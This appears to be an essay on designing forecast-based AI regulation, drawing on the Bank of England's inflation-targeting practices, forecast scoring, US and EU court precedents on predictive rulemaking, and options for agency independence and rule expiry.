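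The Bank of England's July 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* explains that the British government sets the Bank's inflation target at 2%, and that the target is symmetric, so inflation of 0.5% is as much a miss as 3.5%. The Bank's officials decide only how to reach the target. This division of labour is a large part of the case for letting unelected officials set interest rates, because voters can blame ministers for a bad target and officials for missing a good one.

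Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publish their inflation projections and their votes. In April 2026, eight members voted to keep the interest rate at 3.75% and one voted to raise it to 4% (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Report*, April 2026). Members also attend hearings in Parliament and answer to it individually. Taylor's *Report to the Treasury Select Committee* (2026), for example, is a written account of the year.

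The governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, if inflation is more than one percentage point from the target. According to the Bank's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026), the letter must explain why inflation moved and what the Bank is doing about it. Inflation of 3.3% in March 2026 led to one such exchange. The Chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), repeated the Bank's projection that inflation would average 3.1% in the second quarter and return to 3.3% in the third, because the Iran war had raised energy costs. The Chancellor could then hold the Bank to that projection.

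A central bank can miss its target despite a good forecast, or hit it by luck, so the Bank of England now evaluates its forecasts separately from whether it meets the target. Its first such evaluation, the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), followed Bernanke's review, which had asked staff to look especially for errors not caused by surprises in the forecast's assumptions. Since mid-2021 the Bank's forecasts had been too low by nearly two percentage points for inflation and almost three for wage growth, according to Eastern Eye's *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts*. A run of errors in one direction suggests a fault in the method, though a single large shock can also cause such a run.

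Forecasters may also deliberately aim too high or too low. Coroneo cites growing evidence that central banks consider some errors worse than others, which can make a sensible forecast look biased in standard tests. The effect could be very large for AI. If each unit of underestimation does 19 times as much harm as a unit of overestimation, the best single number to plan for is one that the outcome has a 5% chance of exceeding. That number would be too high 95% of the time, even if the forecaster made no mistakes. It is better to publish an honest range and put the caution into the rule's threshold, where people can debate it openly.

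Most of these practices would work without an inflation target:

| Central bank practice | Needs an agreed target? | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal target | Yes | None until legislators decide how much risk is acceptable |
| Open letter after missing the target | Yes | A letter when results fall outside the regulator's own forecast range |
| Published projections with ranges | No | Expected test results in six and twelve months |
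| Recorded votes | No | A vote on each restriction, with reasons for dissent |
| Hearings | No | The same, with closed sessions for dangerous details |
| Outside evaluation | No | Yearly scoring of old forecasts by people who did not make them |

For example, the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A regulator unsure whether the doubling time is 3.6 or 7 months would forecast 49 to 86 hours six months later. If the measured time horizon were then 120 hours, the head of the agency would have to explain in an open letter why the forecast was too low. Readers could judge from the letter whether the agency understands the pace of progress, but not whether it had kept the public safe enough, because nobody has defined how much safety is enough.

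### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

An agency that prevents an attack can look as if it had believed a false alarm. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, describes the same problem in a one-line model:

inflation = *s* + *u* + luck

Here inflation is measured from its target, *s* is the inflationary pressure that some indicator reveals, and *u* is the effect of the bank's policy. If the bank sees a pressure of 3 points and sets *u* to −3, only random shocks move inflation away from the target. If it always offsets the pressure in full, a statistician studying the record will find that the indicator does not predict inflation. The statistician might then advise the bank to ignore the indicator, and if the bank did, inflation would come back.

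Suppose instead that only a private forecaster can see *s*, and the bank offsets whatever inflation the forecaster publicly predicts. If the pressure is 3 points and the forecaster predicts 3, inflation is zero. If the forecaster predicts zero, the bank does nothing and inflation is 3, so both forecasts are wrong. The accurate forecast is 1.5, because the bank then removes 1.5 points and leaves 1.5.

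But the bank can work out that the forecast is now only half the pressure, so it should remove twice the forecast. The accurate forecast then falls to 1, a third of the pressure, and the bank should remove three times that. In general, if the pressure is *s* and the bank removes *k* times the forecast, the accurate forecast is *s*/(1 + *k*), and the bank's best response is to remove 1 + *k* times the forecast. Since *k* never equals 1 + *k*, the forecast and the bank's response never settle.

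This is the *circularity problem*. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, studied it in a fuller model of the economy, with slowly adjusting prices and shocks to both demand and supply. They found that if a central bank strictly targets private forecasts, typically no set of expectations is consistent with the policy those expectations lead to. Private forecasts can still contain useful information, but Bernanke and Woodford concluded that the bank needs its own explicit model. In Woodford's simpler example, the bank would do best to observe *s* directly.

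An AI rule triggered by a published probability of disaster would have the same flaw. Suppose the agency restricts a model whenever forecasters put the chance of a disaster above 5%, and the true chance is 20% without the restriction and 2% with it. No forecast can then be correct, because any forecast above 5% triggers the restriction and lowers the chance to 2%, while any other forecast leaves the model unrestricted and the chance at 20%.

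The solution is to ask forecasters for two probabilities, one for each policy. A forecast of "20% if the company releases the model now, 2% if it waits for safeguards" stays correct whatever the agency decides. Abaluck's sample question about OpenAI has this form because it specifies an earlier release without enhanced safeguards.

### Scoring the parts that can be scored

A forecast that depends on a policy can be scored only if the government follows that policy. Central banks have had this problem too. Coroneo explains that the Bank of England bases its forecasts on the interest rates that financial markets expect, and markets have often been wrong, as in 2010 and 2011, when they expected rate rises that did not happen. When inflation then differs from the forecast, part of the error may come from the assumed interest rates rather than the Bank's understanding of the economy. An AI forecaster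 should likewise state which rules it assumes, even if it assumes that nothing changes.

Forecasters can also predict intermediate measures, which are results that come before the harm and that the rule does not prevent. Suppose a new model is due in the spring, and an agency is considering a 60-day hold so that hospitals can fix flaws in their software. In January, before the agency decides, two forecasters answer four questions. The agency then imposes the hold.

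| Question | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model complete a simulated network attack? | 70% | 20% | Yes |
| Will testers using it find ten serious flaws in hospital software during the hold? | 80% | 30% | Yes |
| With the hold, will there be a serious AI-assisted attack on hospitals within a year? | 10% | 4% | No |
| Without the hold, would there be one? | 40% | 5% | Unknown |

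All of these numbers are invented. The agency never tested Forecaster A's 40% forecast, though a hostile legislator could point to the absence of an attack and accuse A of exaggerating. On the three questions with answers, A's average Brier score is 0.05 and B's is 0.38, where lower is better.

Someone who began with no opinion about whose numbers were better would be about 90% confident in A's after the first two answers. This figure treats the answers as independent, which somewhat overstates the evidence. The absence of attacks is much weaker evidence. Even ten years without an attack under the same rule would lower the 90% only to about 83%, because both forecasters expected most years to pass without one.

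This doesn't show whether the 40% was right. Perhaps the flaws were real but no attacker would have bothered to use them. The agency could learn a little more by running decoy servers that look like a hospital's and leaving the flaws unfixed on them. Break-ins there would suggest what might have happened to real hospitals, unless attackers recognised the decoys.

Forecasters have to record all of this before the decision, including any adjustments they make by judgement. Coroneo recommends that central banks keep such records because they later show whether the model or the forecaster caused an error. The records would also be useful in court.

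### What courts require of a prediction

In the United States, a company can ask a court to strike down a regulation as "arbitrary and capricious". If the regulation rests on a prediction, judges check how the agency reached that prediction but do not require it to come true.

*Baltimore Gas* (1983) is the most favourable precedent for a forecasting agency. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assessed the environmental effects of nuclear power, it assumed that permanently stored waste would not leak. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption and said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The Commission's case was stronger because it had disclosed the uncertainty and used the assumption for a limited purpose. Because the Commission had predicted that no harm would occur, the case also protects an AI agency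 that decides a model is safe.

Courts defer to agencies only within limits, as the *Benzene* case (1980) shows. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level of benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. The Supreme Court threw out the new limit because the agency had not shown that the old one left workers at significant risk. The lead opinion suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was plainly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance. It allowed the agency to err on the side of protecting workers if reputable science supported its assumptions, and did not require mathematical certainty. The agency adopted the same limit in 1987, with estimates of the risk. A court could therefore accept a cautious AI forecast, but only if the agency connected the predicted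 capability to a significant danger.

In *State Farm* (1983), the Court reviewed regulators' decision to cancel a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The regulators had cancelled it because they predicted that manufacturers would choose detachable belts and that drivers would detach them. The Court found that the regulators had not explained why they didn't require airbags alone, and had dismissed the benefits of the belts too quickly. It also held that an agency can't justify a decision just by pointing to "substantial uncertainty". An agency that dropped an AI rule because progress might slow down would have to meet the same standard.

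Under *Loper Bright* (2024), the newest of these American precedents, courts no longer accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute but decide for themselves what it means. The Supreme Court repeated in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a case about the central bank, that a court must "independently interpret the statute". Judges can still defer to an agency about how quickly models will improve. But if a law covers models that "have" a dangerous capability, a court could rule that it does not cover models the agency only expects to have one. Congress could avoid this by writing the power to act on forecasts into the law.

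European courts have made a similar distinction. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers used to make animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. The manufacturer, Pfizer, sued and lost in 2002. The court held that the EU could not act on conjecture that science had not verified, but did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent. The court also allowed the EU to depart from the conclusions of its own scientific committee because the EU had given scientific reasons of comparable weight.

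A projection from measured test results would probably count as more than hypothetical. An estimate of the chance of human extinction, with no intermediate evidence, might not. To be reasonably safe in court on either side of the Atlantic, a forecast-based rule would need a record containing:

- the words in the law that let the agency act before a test shows the capability
- the forecast, with its range, its method and that method's past errors
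- the steps from the capability to serious harm, with evidence for each
- the milder measures that the agency considered, and why it rejected them
- the strongest contrary evidence, and the agency's answer to it.

The agency should also state which result would show the forecast was wrong, and when it will check. None of these cases makes that a general requirement, but doing so would let a court or legislature see whether the agency was willing to be corrected.

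### Who should make the forecast

AI developers can see their unreleased models, and their leaders did better than most outsiders in Todd's review of recent forecasts. But developers also gain or lose the most from any rule based on a forecast.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that company leaders should not set the rules. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere about the dangers, but points out that Anthropic is leading the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public, would benefit from every part of Amodei's plan, and could revise any part that got in its way. Karpf doubts that outside evaluators working inside the company would change much. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to accept them. An AI evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company's employees will eventually apply for a job at the company.

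A rule that helps Anthropic may still be a good rule, so Karpf's argument doesn't settle how fast AI should advance, but it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to decide. The worry about friendly evaluators is less serious for forecasts that get scored. An evaluator who predicts slow progress to please a company could be proved wrong within months, while one who skews a safety judgement may go unnoticed for years.

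Central banks offer one model for separating forecasting from decision-making. According to Coroneo, professional staff in Canada, Norway, Sweden and New Zealand have more responsibility for the forecast than they do at the Bank of England, which leaves policymakers free to concentrate on the decision. Coroneo also cites research finding that policymakers' own forecasts tend to have more strategic content. AI developers could be required to hand over their data and submit their own forecasts. Public staff would then make a separate forecast, and different officials would decide what to do. If developers consistently predicted that capabilities would arrive later than they did, the staff could correct for it.

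### An AI central bank

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a new American agency, preferably with five members. It would investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules that consider costs and benefits, and impose fines. It might have to report on the risks within 90 days of its creation. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to court review. Sunstein is unsure whether the agency should license models and whether AI companies should fund it.

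The emergency power would depend most on forecasts, because an imminent threat has not yet caused harm. It is also the power a president might be most tempted to misuse or block. Sunstein therefore sees a good argument for protecting the commission from political pressure, but thinks Congress probably cannot do so.

The obstacle is the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Congress had allowed presidents to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Court ruled six to three that this limit was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 precedent. Under the ruling, officials who write binding rules, judge cases against companies or sue them for the government exercise the president's power, so the president must be able to fire them at will. Sunstein's commission would write rules and impose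 fines, so the president could almost certainly fire its members at will too.

On the same day, the Court decided in *Trump v. Cook*, by five votes to four, that governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection. The majority reasoned that the Fed follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, which Congress had kept largely free of presidential control. An AI regulator has no such predecessor, and Congress probably couldn't solve this by having the Fed regulate AI, since the Court added that it was not approving new regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy.

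An independent forecasting office might still be possible. The Supreme Court contrasted executive power with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can belong to bodies that assist Congress. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, forecasts what bills will cost but can't block them. A similar office could test models, publish forecasts and score their accuracy, while an agency under the president decided on restrictions. The public could then see if a president ignored a warning.

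That arrangement might fail if the forecast automatically triggered a restriction. A 1985 budget law used deficit forecasts in a similar way. When the projected federal deficit was too large, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, determined spending cuts that the president had to carry out. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that determining the cuts was executing the law, so an official whom Congress could remove could not do it. *Slaughter* relies on *Bowsher*. An independent office can probably publish a forecast, but a court might object if the forecast automatically blocked a release.

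Congress could also require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests. On a commission balanced between the parties, a supermajority rule would give the minority party a say, but it would also slow the commission down. For AI, such a rule would make acting too late more likely if it applied to imposing a hold, and acting too early more likely if it applied to lifting one.

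Independence can also weaken accountability. In the Court's view, voters can't hold a president responsible for officials the president can't fire. This objection is weaker for a central bank when elected politicians set its target. An independent AI regulator with no agreed target would have to choose how much danger the public should accept, and elected politicians have a better claim to make that choice.

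### Standards bodies funded by industry

Some proposals would rely less on a government agency. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under a government regulator's supervision. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that the White House was considering a similar plan.

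The obvious risk is that companies would pay the people who judge them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' products, and the agencies lost public trust when the crisis came. The Council's article proposes that neutral funders pay for the standards and that industry money pay for shared testing equipment. This division seems sensible for forecasts too. Companies could pay for the measurements, but not for the people who decide what the measurements predict. The body would also need the right to test models, because evaluators now depend on each company's permission.

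Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers to model AI oversight on accounting. After *Slaughter*, any federal AI regulator would answer to the president, and Trump had just written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Gadinis would have an independent board write standards and outside auditors check that companies follow them. International accounting standards began in 1973 with a board run by the profession. In 2001 the board became independent of the industry that paid for it, and since 2009 public regulators have had a veto over its members. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

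Accounting took 28 years to move from a professional club to an independent board, which is a long time for AI. Accountants also mostly check things that have already happened. An AI auditor could confirm that a company ran the required tests and recorded its forecast, but not that the forecast was right. And a standards board can't order a company to hold back a model unless a government gives its decisions legal force. Such a board would be most useful for agreeing on how to measure and report capabilities, so that forecasts could be compared.

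### Correcting a rule after the forecast fails

An *expiry date* ends a rule unless someone renews it. A rule based on a false alarm then ends even if nobody gets around to repealing it, but a useful rule can also lapse through neglect. American central banking is an example. As the Supreme Court recounts in *Cook*, Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811 and created a second bank five years later, after severe financial instability. President Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of that bank's charter in 1832, and the country went without a central bank for almost 80 years and through five financial panics.

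Renewal can also become a formality. In 2001 Congress put expiry dates on 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The outcome depends a lot on who has to renew the rule. An AI agency can renew a rule much faster than Congress, so Congress could make a hold lapse after 90 days unless the agency published a new forecast and explained how accurate the old one had been.

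Expiry dates suit an order about a particular model, because testers will know more about it in three months. They are riskier for a general threshold. If the threshold expires, the next model may be much stronger and no rule will cover it.

A *rebuttable presumption* treats something as true until somebody proves otherwise, as the EU does with models above its compute threshold. Since no test can prove that a model will never be dangerous, the burden of proof could shift over time. For the first 90 days, the developer would have to show that its model was safe enough to release. After that, the agency would have to justify continuing to block the release. The agency could act on a forecast at first, but would need better evidence to keep the restriction. Legislators would have to allow more time for dangers that take longer than 90 days to test.

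*Scheduled reviews* make an agency reconsider a rule even if nobody complains. The Fed has reviewed its strategy about every five years. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so even a yearly review could come too late. A law could require a review every six months, or sooner if test results fall outside the forecast range.

Reviews also need a standard for deciding that a forecasting method has failed. Suppose an agency publishes ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. If the ranges are well calibrated and the results independent, five or more misses in ten forecasts would happen only about 3% of the time. After that many misses, the agency should change its method or widen its ranges. At one forecast per quarter, collecting ten results would take two and a half years, so the agency should forecast many different measures from the start,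 even ones that no current rule uses.
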